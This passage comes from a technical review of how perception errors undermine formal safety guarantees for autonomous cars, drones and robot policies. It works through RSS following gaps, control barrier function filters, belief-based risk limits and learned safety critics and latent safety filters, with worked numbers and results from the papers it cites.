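Koopman and colleagues also calculated following gaps for two cars at 25 m/s with different amounts of grip. If the following car can brake at 0.6 g and the front car at 1 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, the gap is 40.5 m. If the following car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, the gap rises to 695 m. Keeping the larger gap on a dry summer road would make the car useless, so they propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, each with its own worst case. The car then has to recognise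 which region it is in, and that again depends on perception.

### When the measured gap or speed is wrong

The RSS proof takes the true distance and speeds as given. Koopman and colleagues point out that the model assumes the distance is known, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) acknowledges that perception errors can make its safety conditions wrong.

In the 40.5 m example, suppose the following car measures a gap of 40.5 m and finds it safe, but the true gap is 34.5 m. If the front car then brakes at 1 g and the following car does the least that RSS requires, they collide at about 8.4 m/s (30 km/h). An error in speed can do similar harm. If the front car is travelling at 22 m/s but the sensors measure 25 m/s, the required gap is about 48 m, 7 m more than the following car calculates. If the following car doesn't detect the front car, it doesn't calculate a gap.

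*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) suggests adding distance to allow for small sensor errors. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a stricter version, which permits an action only if it is safe for every state of the world consistent with the measurements. If the gap may be wrong by 5 m and the front car's speed by 2 m/s, the car in the example would need a measured gap of about 50 m. If the true state lies within the assumed errors 99% of the time, the action is safe at least 99% of the time, as long as the other RSS assumptions hold.

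Errors in the other direction make the car brake unnecessarily. Weast considers this only uncomfortable as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but notes that they often follow too closely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it can be dangerous at high speed.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect a car to solve part of this problem in heavy fog by slowing down when its affected sensors indicate that high speed is dangerous. This works only if the system detects that its perception is degraded. In Guo and Song's tests, AutoVLA often planned to drive farther when glare or dirt hid the hazard.

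### Adjusting the gap to the conditions

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, made the adjustment explicit. A vision-language model labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting from the front camera. The controller uses the surface label to set the braking term in the RSS formula, and the other labels to calculate a visibility score o from 0 to 1. It then adds a margin to the gap:

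Δ = (d₀ + τ·v)(1 − o)^α

Here d₀ is a fixed buffer, τ makes the margin grow with speed, and α is between 0 and 1. The formula adds a large margin even for a moderate loss of visibility, although the paper describes that margin as small. With α = 0.5, a score of 0.7 already adds 55% of the full buffer, so the formula is more cautious than the description.

In simulated tests where the car ahead braked hard, the controller succeeded in all 54 runs, while the same controller with fixed good-weather settings succeeded in 81.5%. Nine of the fixed controller's ten failures happened on snow on a clear, well-lit night. In most of these, it left the lane because its settings assumed dry-road grip. On a wet road in heavy rain at night, it failed only once in 18 runs. The result is good evidence for adapting to grip but provides little evidence about the visibility margin.

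The labels can also arrive late, because the model processes the scene every 2 s and takes about 1.2 s to produce a label. A car at 25 m/s could travel 80 m into fog before its settings change. The margin depends on scores assigned to labels such as "dense fog" rather than on a measured detection range, so the formal guarantee is only as reliable as those scores.

### Obstacles that appear suddenly and traffic from behind

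All of these rules need a known bound on the error, which engineers can measure only for the objects and conditions they test. The rules also assume that an obstacle enters the detection range at its far edge, but a child who steps out from behind a parked car may be only 7 m away when the car first detects them. With the dry-road values, a car travelling at 30 km/h would hit the child at about 21 km/h, while a car travelling at 20 km/h would stop in just over 5 m.

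RSS allows a car to assume that a hidden pedestrian won't suddenly enter its path. Koopman and colleagues explain that some assumption like this is necessary because treating every parked car as if it hid a child would bring traffic to a standstill. They suggest that the car become more cautious when there are signs of risk, such as children nearby or a ball rolling into the street, but fog can hide those signs too.

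People near a robot can also move unexpectedly. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) note that standard filters assume a constant walking speed, which makes the predicted separation inaccurate and causes unnecessary stops. Their method also uses the person's acceleration. Acceleration is harder to measure than position, so poor sensing may reduce the benefit.

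On a fast road, slowing down raises a car's risk of being hit from behind. Suppose a car obeys the stopping rule in fog and drives at 13.6 m/s, while a human driver approaches from behind at 30 m/s. With a reaction time of 1.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², that driver has to notice the slow car at least 47 m away to avoid hitting it. If the slow car drove at 20 m/s, about 23 m would be enough, but it could no longer stop within its 30 m detection range. RSS makes the driver behind responsible for keeping the gap, but that doesn't prevent the collision. When the speed that its sensors allow is far below the speed of traffic, the car may have no safe speed on that road.

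## Widening control constraints to cover perception error

A stopping rule gives the highest safe speed for a known detection range and error. A control barrier function gives a similar limit for almost any constraint that engineers can write as h(x) ≥ 0, and the robot recalculates the limit many times a second.

For the robot approaching a wall, h is again the distance d minus the smallest distance allowed, d_min. The barrier condition limits how fast this margin may shrink:

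rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

The margin shrinks at the robot's speed v, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − d_min)

With α = 1 per second, d = 1.3 m and d_min = 0.3 m, the limit is 1.0 m/s. At 0.8 m it is 0.5 m/s, and at 0.3 m it is zero. A robot that always drives at the limit halves its remaining margin every 0.7 s and never reaches d_min.

The value of α determines how late the robot may brake. To stay at the speed limit, the robot must decelerate at α·v, which is 1 m/s² at 1 m/s when α = 1. With α = 5, the limit at 1.3 m would be 5 m/s, and the robot would need to brake at 25 m/s², which is more than its wheels could provide.

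If the sensor may overestimate the distance by up to 0.4 m, the robot should subtract 0.4 m from its measurement. At a measured 1.3 m, this lowers the speed limit from 1.0 to 0.6 m/s. The table shows what happens when a robot drives at the limit while its sensor overestimates the distance by a constant amount.

| Overestimate | No allowance for error | Allowance of 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stops 0.3 m from the wall | Stops 0.7 m from the wall |
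| 0.4 m | Hits the wall at 0.1 m/s | Stops 0.3 m from the wall |
| 0.6 m | Hits the wall at 0.3 m/s | Stops 0.1 m from the wall |
| 0.8 m | Hits the wall at 0.5 m/s | Hits the wall at 0.1 m/s |

When the sensor is accurate, the allowance makes the robot stop 0.4 m earlier than it needs to. Once the error exceeds 0.4 m, every extra centimetre of error brings the robot a centimetre closer to the wall. With an overestimate of 0.6 m, the robot still stops at a measured 0.7 m, as it would with a perfect sensor.

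### The safety filter and its guarantee

In general, a robot's state x changes at a rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how it moves by itself and g describes the effect of the action u. A safety filter takes the policy's proposed action and solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α·h(x)

Here ∇h is the slope of h, so the left side of the constraint is the rate at which the margin changes. If the limit is 1.0 m/s, the filter leaves a policy output of 0.4 m/s unchanged and reduces an output of 1.5 m/s to 1.0 m/s. Engineers can place such a filter after any policy, including a VLA.

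As Dean and colleagues state the guarantee, a system that starts in the safe set stays there if its actions always meet the condition and don't jump as the state changes. The guarantee also assumes that f and g describe the robot correctly, that the motors can deliver whatever action the filter chooses, and that the filter knows the true state.

The speed limit for the wall also relies on the robot being able to change speed instantly. For a robot that controls its acceleration, h must depend on speed as well as position, so errors in the measured speed also matter.

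Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, point out that standard filters need the value and slope of h everywhere, even for obstacles beyond the sensor's range. Their filter switches the constraint on gradually as the margin shrinks to a chosen width. Their proof puts no limit on the strength of actions, so the constraint could come on very late and still work. A real robot has limited brakes, so the constraint has to come on while the obstacle is still farther away than the stopping distance, and in fog the robot's sensors may not reach that far.

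### A known worst-case error

Dean and colleagues' measurement-robust barrier function makes the condition stricter by an amount that depends on the largest possible error ε:

∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −α·h(x̂)

The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ bound how quickly the robot's own drift, the term α·h and the effect of the action, respectively, can change between nearby states. For the wall, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ is α, so the formula gives the same 0.6 m/s as before. When L₃ isn't zero, strong actions need a larger margin because it is less certain which way they will push the robot.

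If the error stays within ε and some action always meets the condition, the robot stays in the original safe set. Dean and colleagues also calculate the largest error that each state can tolerate, which engineers can use to decide where to collect more training images. In their model, part of the perception error falls with the square root of the number of training images from similar states, so halving that part takes four times as many images.

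They tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance. A model trained on 800 images estimated the robot's position and tilt from a fixed camera. The robot left the safe set with the standard filter but stayed inside it with the measurement-robust one, which had ε set to 0.2. The largest error in the second run was 0.201, slightly above that bound. They ran each filter once, under constant lighting. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues later used the approach on a real Segway with an onboard stereo camera (*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, 2021).

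### A margin that needs no error bound

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose a robust barrier function whose extra term doesn't contain the size of the error:

∇h·(f + gu) + α·h ≥ γ₁·y + γ₂·y², where y = ‖∇h·g‖

Here y measures how strongly the action affects the margin, and the engineer chooses γ₁ and γ₂. For the wall, y is 1, so the speed limit falls by γ₁ + γ₂. With both set to 0.2 m/s, the limit at a measured 1.3 m is again 0.6 m/s.

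In this example, the engineer has chosen the margin as a speed instead of deriving it from a distance error, but the size of the error still determines what the margin guarantees. Small errors leave the original safe set intact. When the error is too large for that, the method adds a formula for calculating the size of the wider set that results. For the wall and an error of 0.6 m, the formula gives a guaranteed distance of at least 0.1 m, which matches the table.

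A measurement-robust barrier does not provide this guarantee once the error exceeds its bound. In one of the paper's simulations, a system that started slightly outside its safe set diverged under the measurement-robust filter when the error was large, but stayed within a bounded region under the robust filter. If the robot's actions have no limits, a robust barrier also exists whenever an ordinary one does, while a measurement-robust barrier may not.

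Choosing γ₁ and γ₂ takes some trial and error. Increasing them gives more protection at first, but it also makes the action change sharply in response to small changes in the state estimate, which eventually makes the robot less tolerant of error. In a simulated corridor, the standard filter broke the constraint at an error setting of 0.1. With the same error and γ₁ and γ₂ both set to 2, the robot kept to the middle of the corridor instead of following its planned path.

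### A probability over possible positions

A worst-case bound treats an unlikely error like a common one. A belief barrier function instead limits the probability of breaking the constraint. The version by Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, works with an unknown number of moving objects:

1. A tracking filter represents where objects might be, and how they might be moving, with thousands of points called particles. Their weights add up to the expected number of objects.
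2. The designer chooses a risk level τ, the highest acceptable probability that any object is in the forbidden zone around the robot.
3. The total weight Λ of the particles in that zone must satisfy e^(−Λ) ≥ 1 − τ, or equivalently Λ ≤ ln(1/(1 − τ)).
4. The barrier function ignores as many of the worst particles as the limit allows and uses roughly the smallest margin among the rest.
5. A safety filter then changes the action as little as possible to keep that margin positive.

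Suppose 1,000 particles represent one person, so each has a weight of 0.001. With τ = 5%, the limit on Λ is 0.051, and at most 51 particles may be in the forbidden zone. With τ = 1%, at most 10 particles may be there.

The proof covers the time between sensor readings. A new reading can immediately put particles in the forbidden zone, for example when an object comes out from behind another, and no action can undo that. Han and colleagues therefore run the filter at a stricter risk level to leave a margin. With a target of 5% and a working level of 1%, a new reading can add about 41 of the 1,000 particles before the risk exceeds the target. The controller doesn't ensure that the robot restores this margin before the next reading.

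In one simulation, a robot had to keep four moving objects in view. It lost at least one object in 49 of 100 runs when the filter used the average position of each cluster of particles, and in 31 runs when it used the most heavily weighted particle. When the filter used the whole distribution, the robot lost an object in none of the runs at a 1% risk level and in 5 at a 20% risk level. The filters all used the same tracking method, so this is good evidence for using the whole distribution.

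In another set of simulations, on obstacle avoidance, the belief barrier had collisions in 0–1% of runs, compared with 19–64% for a filter based on the distance to the nearest measured points. But that filter ignored the obstacles' movement, so much of the gain may come from predicting motion. The belief barrier was also slower, and in one scenario it did not reach the goal in time in about 8% of runs.

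The researchers then tested the filter on an underwater robot with a 3D sonar in a tank. When an obstacle came straight at it, the robot moved away in time, but it became unsafe with the simpler filter. An operator also steered the robot towards wooden posts and another moving robot at about 0.2 m/s, and the filter changed the commands to keep a safe distance. The paper gives no failure rate for these trials. Motion-capture cameras supplied the robot's own position, so only its knowledge of the obstacles depended on sonar.

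The 5% is the tracking filter's probability, which may be wrong. A standard filter multiplies an object's weight by 1 − p after each scan that misses it, where p is the assumed chance of detection. If p is 0.9, two misses leave 1% of the weight. The person in the example would then have a total weight of 0.01, below the limit of 0.051, and the robot could drive straight through them without violating the limit. In fog or murky water, two misses in a row may be common, so p has to fall when the sensor degrades.

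### Small drones with degraded satellite positioning

Safety filters normally change the policy's action. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares this with changing what the policy observes. Its simulations had about 65 delivery drones in each episode, flying crossing and merging routes. Every second, a learned policy on each drone chose to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Two drones coming within 100 m of each other counted as a near-collision.

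The policy was trained on accurate positions. In the tests, satellite-positioning errors grew with a severity R from 0 to 1, up to 60 m in each horizontal coordinate and 2 m/s in speed. The errors always hid danger as well as possible by making drones appear farther apart and less likely to meet. This is more like an attack than ordinary signal reflections from buildings, which would sometimes make drones appear closer together.

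Both filters first calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reported positions and an assumed severity. At an assumed severity of 0.7, each drone could be 42 m from its reported position in each coordinate, so two drones could be up to 84 m closer than they appeared.

- The action filter checked each of the three actions against a barrier condition in that worst case and picked the permitted one closest to the policy's choice.
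- The observation filter gave the worst-case positions and speeds to the policy and used whatever action it chose.

With the assumed severity at 0.7, near-collisions per episode, averaged over 100 episodes, were:

| Actual severity R | Policy alone | With observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

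Averaged over all severities, the filter reduced the near-collision rate from 0.24 to 0.02 and raised the average minimum separation from 250 to 375 m. With accurate positioning, there were 8 near-collisions in 100 episodes with the filter and 2 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the assumed severity was 0.1, the filter gave little protection once R reached 0.25. When it was 1.0, the filter caused false alarms when the signal was good.

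The action filter made no measurable difference at any assumed severity. Permitted actions were almost always available, so a lack of options doesn't explain the result. Zongo and Wei argue that the barrier has a horizon of only one second, so the filter interrupts the manoeuvres the policy has learned to use to resolve conflicts over many steps.

The barrier's formula supports this explanation. For two drones at distance r and closing speed c, it is

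h = r² − 100² − T·r·c

where T sets how much weight closing speed gets. For drones 300 m apart and closing at 20 m/s, h is +50,000 with T = 5 s but −40,000 with T = 20 s. At the higher setting, the filter treats an ordinary encounter as already unsafe. With T = 20 s, the action filter did worse than no filter, while the observation filter worked about equally well at every setting.

Zongo and Wei note that action filtering, unlike observation filtering, can still offer a formal guarantee. But near-collisions continued even when the filter assumed the highest severity, so at least one of the guarantee's assumptions must have failed in the simulation. The assumption that the other drone keeps its speed for the next second likely failed, because every drone was adjusting its own speed.

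The result may not extend to other robots. The action filter had only three coarse actions and a hand-written barrier, and a barrier trained together with the policy might do better. Observation filtering was also easy here because the policy's input was a list of positions and speeds. For a policy that takes camera images, an engineer would have to produce an image of the worst case, which is much harder than moving a coordinate by 42 m.

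### Error bounds measured in clear conditions

Each of these methods depends on knowing how wrong perception can be, either to set the margin or to work out what it guarantees. For a learned perception model, engineers usually measure the error on test data, sometimes with conformal prediction. As with alarm thresholds, error estimates from clear weather may not hold in fog, where the real error can exceed the margin.

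*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that the bound on the error rate loosens by an amount that depends on how far the test conditions are from the calibration conditions, and in practice nobody knows that distance. Calibrating separately for each type of weather would instead require only a weather label for each image, but the car would have to assign that label correctly.

Yun and Azizan let the margin change with the perception model's uncertainty:

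margin = φ × uncertainty score

where φ is the largest ratio of error to uncertainty score in the calibration data. Suppose the worst calibration case is an error of 5 cm at a score of 1, so φ is 5 cm. If fog raises the score to 8, the margin grows to 40 cm. If fog leaves the score at 1, the margin stays at 5 cm however large the real error is.

In simulated fog, the robot collided in 97% of trials with the standard filter and in none with the adaptive margin. The adaptive margin also prevented every collision between the small race car and unfamiliar obstacles. But these inputs were easy to recognise as unfamiliar, since the uncertainty scores separated them almost perfectly from the training scenes. Light haze might increase perception error without raising the score as clearly.

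The margin also didn't reliably bound the perception error. In the race-car test, the best-performing version covered the actual distance error only 21% of the time and the angle error 54% of the time. The car avoided collisions anyway, perhaps because many of the errors were in a harmless direction or because the filter had turned it away early. The safety theorem therefore doesn't explain the zero collision rate, which may not hold with other obstacles or speeds.

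### When the margin leaves no safe action

The version of the adaptive margin that measured disagreement among several networks covered the angle error almost every time. But it left the race car stuck in 66.3% of runs, compared with 3.9% for the best version. Even with the best version, including a few unusual calibration points more than doubled φ for distance and left the car stuck in 71.7% of runs.

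In a narrow corridor, a margin for perception error can rule out every action. If a robot must stay 0.3 m from both walls and its position may be wrong by 0.4 m, it needs a measured 0.7 m on each side. In the middle of a corridor 1.2 m wide, it has only 0.6 m. With α = 1 per second, each wall's condition requires the robot to move away from that wall at 0.1 m/s or faster, so no action satisfies both. A wheeled robot can stand still when this happens, but standing still isn't an option for a robot that has to keep moving to stay upright.

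*A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) gives an example that behaves like a ball on a hilltop. The ball must stay between −1 and 1, but it rolls away from the centre unless pushed back. At 0.8 it needs a leftward push of at least 0.575, and at −0.8 it needs an equal rightward push. If its estimated position is 0 but may be off by 0.8, the ball could be at either point, so a push in either direction could be wrong.

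The remedy is a second barrier function that keeps the system away from states where this can happen. It confines the system to states where the direction of a helpful action is known, which for an obstacle means choosing a side and staying on it. In simulation, an earlier method led the system from several starting points into a region with no permitted action, and the new method avoided that region. The guarantee covers systems with a single control input of unlimited strength, but not the hilltop, which has a boundary on both sides.

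Rober and colleagues compared several filters on a simulated flying drone that had to pass an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. At a high error setting, the results over 1,000 runs each were:

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Safe but out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 0.5 ms |
| Robust barrier, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 0.5 ms |
| Robust barrier, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1.0 | 3.8% | 0% | 0.6 ms |
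| Action must be safe for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 45 ms |
| Worst case for drift only | 0% | 0% | 2.3 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.6 ms |

Robust barriers with fixed settings allowed unsafe runs because their margin didn't grow with the error. A filter that required each action to be safe for every possible state prevented these runs, but the drone sometimes couldn't choose which side of the obstacle to pass. The filter also took 45 ms per step, which would be too slow for a controller that runs 50 times a second.

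Rober and colleagues' own filter assumes the worst case for how the margin would change without any action, but uses the estimated state to decide which way an action pushes, so it can commit to a side. Safety isn't guaranteed if the estimate has that direction wrong, although the filter can check afterwards whether the chosen action is certainly safe. In the last row, a neural network learned the margin from this filter and then from simulated runs, and it has no formal guarantee. On the real four-legged robot, the learned margin had no failures in 10 runs, while the standard filter failed in 3 of 10. However, the researchers had given it an error limit that covered both the drift and the error they added, and a robot in fog wouldn't have such a limit.

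A more common remedy is to let the filter relax the constraint by an amount δ and to add a penalty p·δ² to the optimisation's objective. The optimisation then always has a solution, but the guarantee does not hold when δ is above zero.

If the penalty p is too small, the robot can drive towards an obstacle even when it could back away. Suppose the robot measures 0.5 m to the wall with an allowance of 0.4 m, so its limit is −0.2 m/s and it should back away, but the policy wants to drive forward at 1 m/s. With p = 100, the robot backs away at 0.19 m/s, whereas with p = 1 it drives towards the wall at 0.4 m/s. In simulation, Han and colleagues allowed this relaxation only when no strict solution existed, but on the underwater robot they left it on all the time so that the filter would run fast enough. A robot could record δ as it runs and slow down or stop when the value is large.

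## Learned safety constraints that depend on the same cameras

The barrier filters in the previous section need a position for every obstacle, which a VLA doesn't produce. Developers can instead train the policy to avoid unsafe outcomes, or attach a filter that identifies hazards from images. A trained constraint depends on the policy's cameras, and an attached filter often uses the same ones. *SafeDojo* (2026) lists better sensing as another approach.

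### Training with a cost budget

SafeVLA (2025) trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected safety cost within a budget. Its benchmark, Safety-CHORES, puts a simulated household robot among hazards such as fragile objects, dangerous equipment and tight corners. As Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, describe this kind of training, the policy learns to maximise

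E[Σ γᵗ(r − λc)]

Here r is the reward at each step, c is the safety cost, and γ is slightly below 1, so that later steps count less. The multiplier λ sets how heavily the safety cost is penalised. It rises while the average cost is over the budget and falls when the cost is under it. After training, the robot runs the policy without calculating c or λ.

Because the budget applies to the average cost, a budget of 2 per episode allows a cost of 20 in one episode out of ten if the other nine have zero cost. The average is also taken over the images used in training, and nothing adjusts λ if the camera later delivers different images.

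### A critic that estimates whether the robot can stay safe

A cost registers a violation only when it happens, which may be too late. Suppose a robot is 0.5 m from a wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s, and its brakes can decelerate it at 2 m/s². It needs 1 m to stop, so no action can prevent the collision, even though its cost is still zero.

ShieldVLA trains a second network, called a safety critic, to recognise such states. The critic estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on. It learns from the rule

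Q(o, a) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(o) + γ·min{ℓ(o), Q(o′, a′)}

where o is the current image, a is the action, ℓ is the current margin, and o′ and a′ are the next image and action. If the margins ahead are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, and γ is close to 1, then Q is about −0.1. The state counts as unsafe even though the current margin is 0.5.

The training works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model scores each training image for several hazards, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the room left to manoeuvre. A formula fitted to whether each whole episode was safe converts the scores into the margin ℓ.
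2. The critic learns Q from these margins.
3. If Q is above a small threshold for the policy's action, training improves the policy only at its task. If Q is below the threshold, training ignores the task and shifts the action in the direction that raises Q.
4. The finished policy runs alone, without the critic.

Across five simulated tasks, ShieldVLA's rate of reaching the goal without a violation was 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. The paper also reports a 57% lower safety cost, but the reductions on the individual tasks average only about 47%.

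The critic seems to account for most of the reduction in cost, and the switching rule in step 3 for the increase in success. On a task with a small wheeled robot, SafeVLA had a cost of 14.6 and succeeded in 34% of episodes. When Tayal and Nambi used their critic as an ordinary penalty, the cost fell to 7.8 and success stayed about the same, at 33%. Adding the switching rule lowered the cost slightly, to 6.9, and raised success to 54%.

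These gains are surprising because the image scores were poor. On the household navigation task, the scores separated images from safe and unsafe episodes with an AUROC of 55%, barely better than guessing. Some of this overlap is unavoidable because an unsafe episode contains many harmless images, but the critic still learned from a very noisy signal.

### Tests with altered colours and lighting

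Tayal and Nambi then tested the trained policies on images unlike those used in training. They replaced the main colour of the obstacles or scene with new ones (purple, teal and dark green for the wheeled robot), made the lighting dim or warm, and finally combined the two changes. The average safety costs per episode were:

| Task | Method | Normal | New colours | New lighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
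| Household navigation | SafeVLA | 1.82 | 3.42 | 2.33 | 3.27 |
| Household navigation | ShieldVLA | 1.44 | 1.17 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Fetching an object | SafeVLA | 8.98 | 15.10 | 8.33 | 12.66 |
| Fetching an object | ShieldVLA | 5.50 | 6.20 | 6.33 | 7.18 |
| Wheeled robot | SafeVLA | 14.6 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Wheeled robot | ShieldVLA | 6.9 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 10.7 |

On household navigation, ShieldVLA's cost fell by an average of 0.49 across the three kinds of change, while SafeVLA's rose by an average of 1.19. On fetching, ShieldVLA's cost rose by 1.07 and SafeVLA's by 3.05. ShieldVLA had the lower cost in every condition.

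The SafeVLA results show how a budget can fail when the images change. The paper lists a budget of 2.32 for household navigation. If SafeVLA was trained with that budget, it stayed within it on normal images but exceeded it on images with new colours.

The paper attributes ShieldVLA's advantage to the critic becoming more cautious under visual uncertainty, which makes the policy switch to recovery earlier, but it doesn't report a test of this. It gives no critic values for the altered images, and the critic wasn't supposed to be running in these tests, since the finished policy works without it. The policy may instead have learned habits that happen to carry over to new colours. The paper also gives no error bars for these tests, so part of the advantage could be chance. Comparing the critic's values on the same scenes before and after the change would show whether it becomes more cautious.

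The test also provides little evidence about degraded perception. A purple obstacle is as visible as a red one, and only the dim lighting resembles a loss of signal. The test included no fog, blur, noise or sensor faults.

### AEGIS and the obstacle it names

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe a filter called AEGIS, which works in five steps:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and the camera image and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
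2. An object detector looks for that name in the image. AEGIS keeps the box with the highest confidence.
3. Two depth views turn the box into a cloud of 3D points. AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, which may be errors, and keeps the largest cluster.
4. It fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the remaining points and uses another ellipsoid for the gripper.
5. A barrier filter limits how fast the two ellipsoids may approach each other.

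Hu and colleagues created the SafeLIBERO benchmark by adding obstacles to LIBERO tasks. AEGIS raised the share of π0.5 episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. It also raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then got in its way. On the long tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Avoiding an obstacle can move the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, and the policy may not recover from them.

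The filter is proven to keep the gripper from hitting the obstacle, provided that AEGIS has identified the right object and the ellipsoid completely encloses it. Even with clear images, collisions occurred in 31% of episodes, and Hu and colleagues attribute them mainly to perception errors. AEGIS can identify the wrong object, misjudge the obstacle's position or trim away part of the obstacle. The filter also doesn't protect the rest of the arm.

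### A filter that uses the policy's attention

AEGIS needs to identify the object the robot is supposed to touch, or it would stop the robot from picking up anything. Vision-language models are too slow to do this at every step, so filters of this kind usually examine the scene once, at the start. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy to identify the object instead.

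A VLA contains many attention heads, small units that control how much each part of the image contributes to the output. One head in π0.5 gave most weight to whichever object the arm was about to approach. The filter uses it as follows:

1. At the start, a segmentation model outlines every movable object, and the filter fits an ellipsoid around each.
2. At every step, it updates the position of each ellipsoid but not its shape. If the arm hides an object, the ellipsoid stays where it was.
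3. It adds up the head's attention to each object over recent frames and divides by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't win by size alone.
4. If one object is clearly ahead, the filter treats it as the target and all the others as obstacles. If none is, every object counts as an obstacle.
5. A barrier filter corrects the action, or stops the arm if no action is safe.

Park and colleagues compared it with a stand-in for AEGIS that got the obstacle's outline from the simulator at the start and never updated it. Averaged over the four SafeLIBERO suites, the share of episodes with a collision was:

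| Obstacle | No filter | Located once | Attention-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target | 88% | 18% | 24% |
| Still, in the arm's path | 77% | 24% | 31% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

Updating the positions made a large difference when the obstacle moved. With still obstacles, the attention-guided filter did slightly worse than the filter with an exact outline. The exact-outline filter still had collisions in about a fifth of episodes, which suggests that perception errors don't fully explain AEGIS's collisions. Contacts by the unprotected upper arm, or with objects that had no ellipsoid, could account for some of them.

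### What happens when the obstacle isn't detected

Neither paper tested degraded images, but the designs show what would follow from a missed or misplaced obstacle:

| Perception failure | AEGIS | Attention-guided filter |
|---|---|---|
| The obstacle is missing from the start | The policy's action passes unchanged, or the filter avoids some other object | The obstacle has no ellipsoid, so it has no constraint |
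| The obstacle appears in the wrong place | The filter protects the wrong space | The same, until a later frame corrects it |
| The obstacle moves after the start | The filter protects its old position | The ellipsoid follows it if the camera can still see it |
| The policy heads for the wrong object | The filter blocks it only if that object is the named obstacle | The filter may accept the wrong object as the target |

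AEGIS instructs its vision-language model to name an obstacle, preferably from a prepared list. In a badly blurred image, the model might name a plausible object that isn't visible, much as the models in DriveBench answered questions about black images. The detector would then return its best match, however poor, and the barrier function would steer the gripper around the wrong object.

When attention is unclear, the attention-guided filter treats every object on its list as an obstacle. If glare hides a glass at the start and keeps it off the list, the filter can still drive the arm through it. Listed objects can be at risk too. If blur makes the policy mistake a person's hand for the cup, the attention head may point clearly at the hand. The filter would then remove the hand from the obstacles, because it permits contact with whatever the policy is reaching for.

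The attention signal might help detect failures. In 80 long episodes, weak early attention to the target distinguished failures from successes with an AUROC of 89%. Park and colleagues expect noise to make attention more diffuse in weaker policies, but they didn't measure this.

### Predicting danger inside a world model

Some dangers have no obvious obstacle to enclose in an ellipsoid. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, wanted a robot arm to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. Their latent safety filter relies on a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions:

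1. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers z, called the latent state.
2. The world model predicts the next latent state for a given action.
3. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, is negative when a failure such as a spill is visible.
4. The filter learns a value V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}, where z′ is the next latent state and the maximum is over the possible actions. V is negative if every course of action leads to failure.
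5. When the policy proposes an action, the filter predicts its result. If V is too low there, a fallback policy takes over and chooses the action that keeps V highest.

The filter uses the same idea as ShieldVLA's critic but keeps running after training. In a simulated task with blocks, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier detected a failure only at step 28, after they had fallen.

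The filter kept a simulated car safe for 240 of 250 starting points. A version given the car's exact position kept it safe for 246, so relying on clear images instead reduced safety only slightly. On a real robot arm, a deliberately careless policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle.

Nakamura and colleagues also replayed one unsafe movement with different bags and a different background. The filter still worked with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer and behave differently when lifted. The filter protects only against outcomes that its world model can predict. These single demonstrations suggest that the encoder handled the changes in appearance, but the world model couldn't predict how the stiffer bags would behave.

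### Treating uncertainty as a state to avoid

A world model can also predict that an action is safe in situations its training data doesn't cover. In one example, the training data never showed a car entering a forbidden area. When the model simulated driving into that area, its predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place, so the original filter would have accepted the action.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, address this by treating high uncertainty as a failure in its own right. They train five to ten small networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much they disagree:

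u = H(combined prediction) − average H(single prediction)

H measures how spread out a prediction is. If five networks make confident but different predictions, the combined prediction is much more spread out than each one, and u is high. If they all make the same prediction, u is zero.

Conformal prediction sets a threshold ε from familiar runs, and the filter replaces the margin ℓ(z) with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

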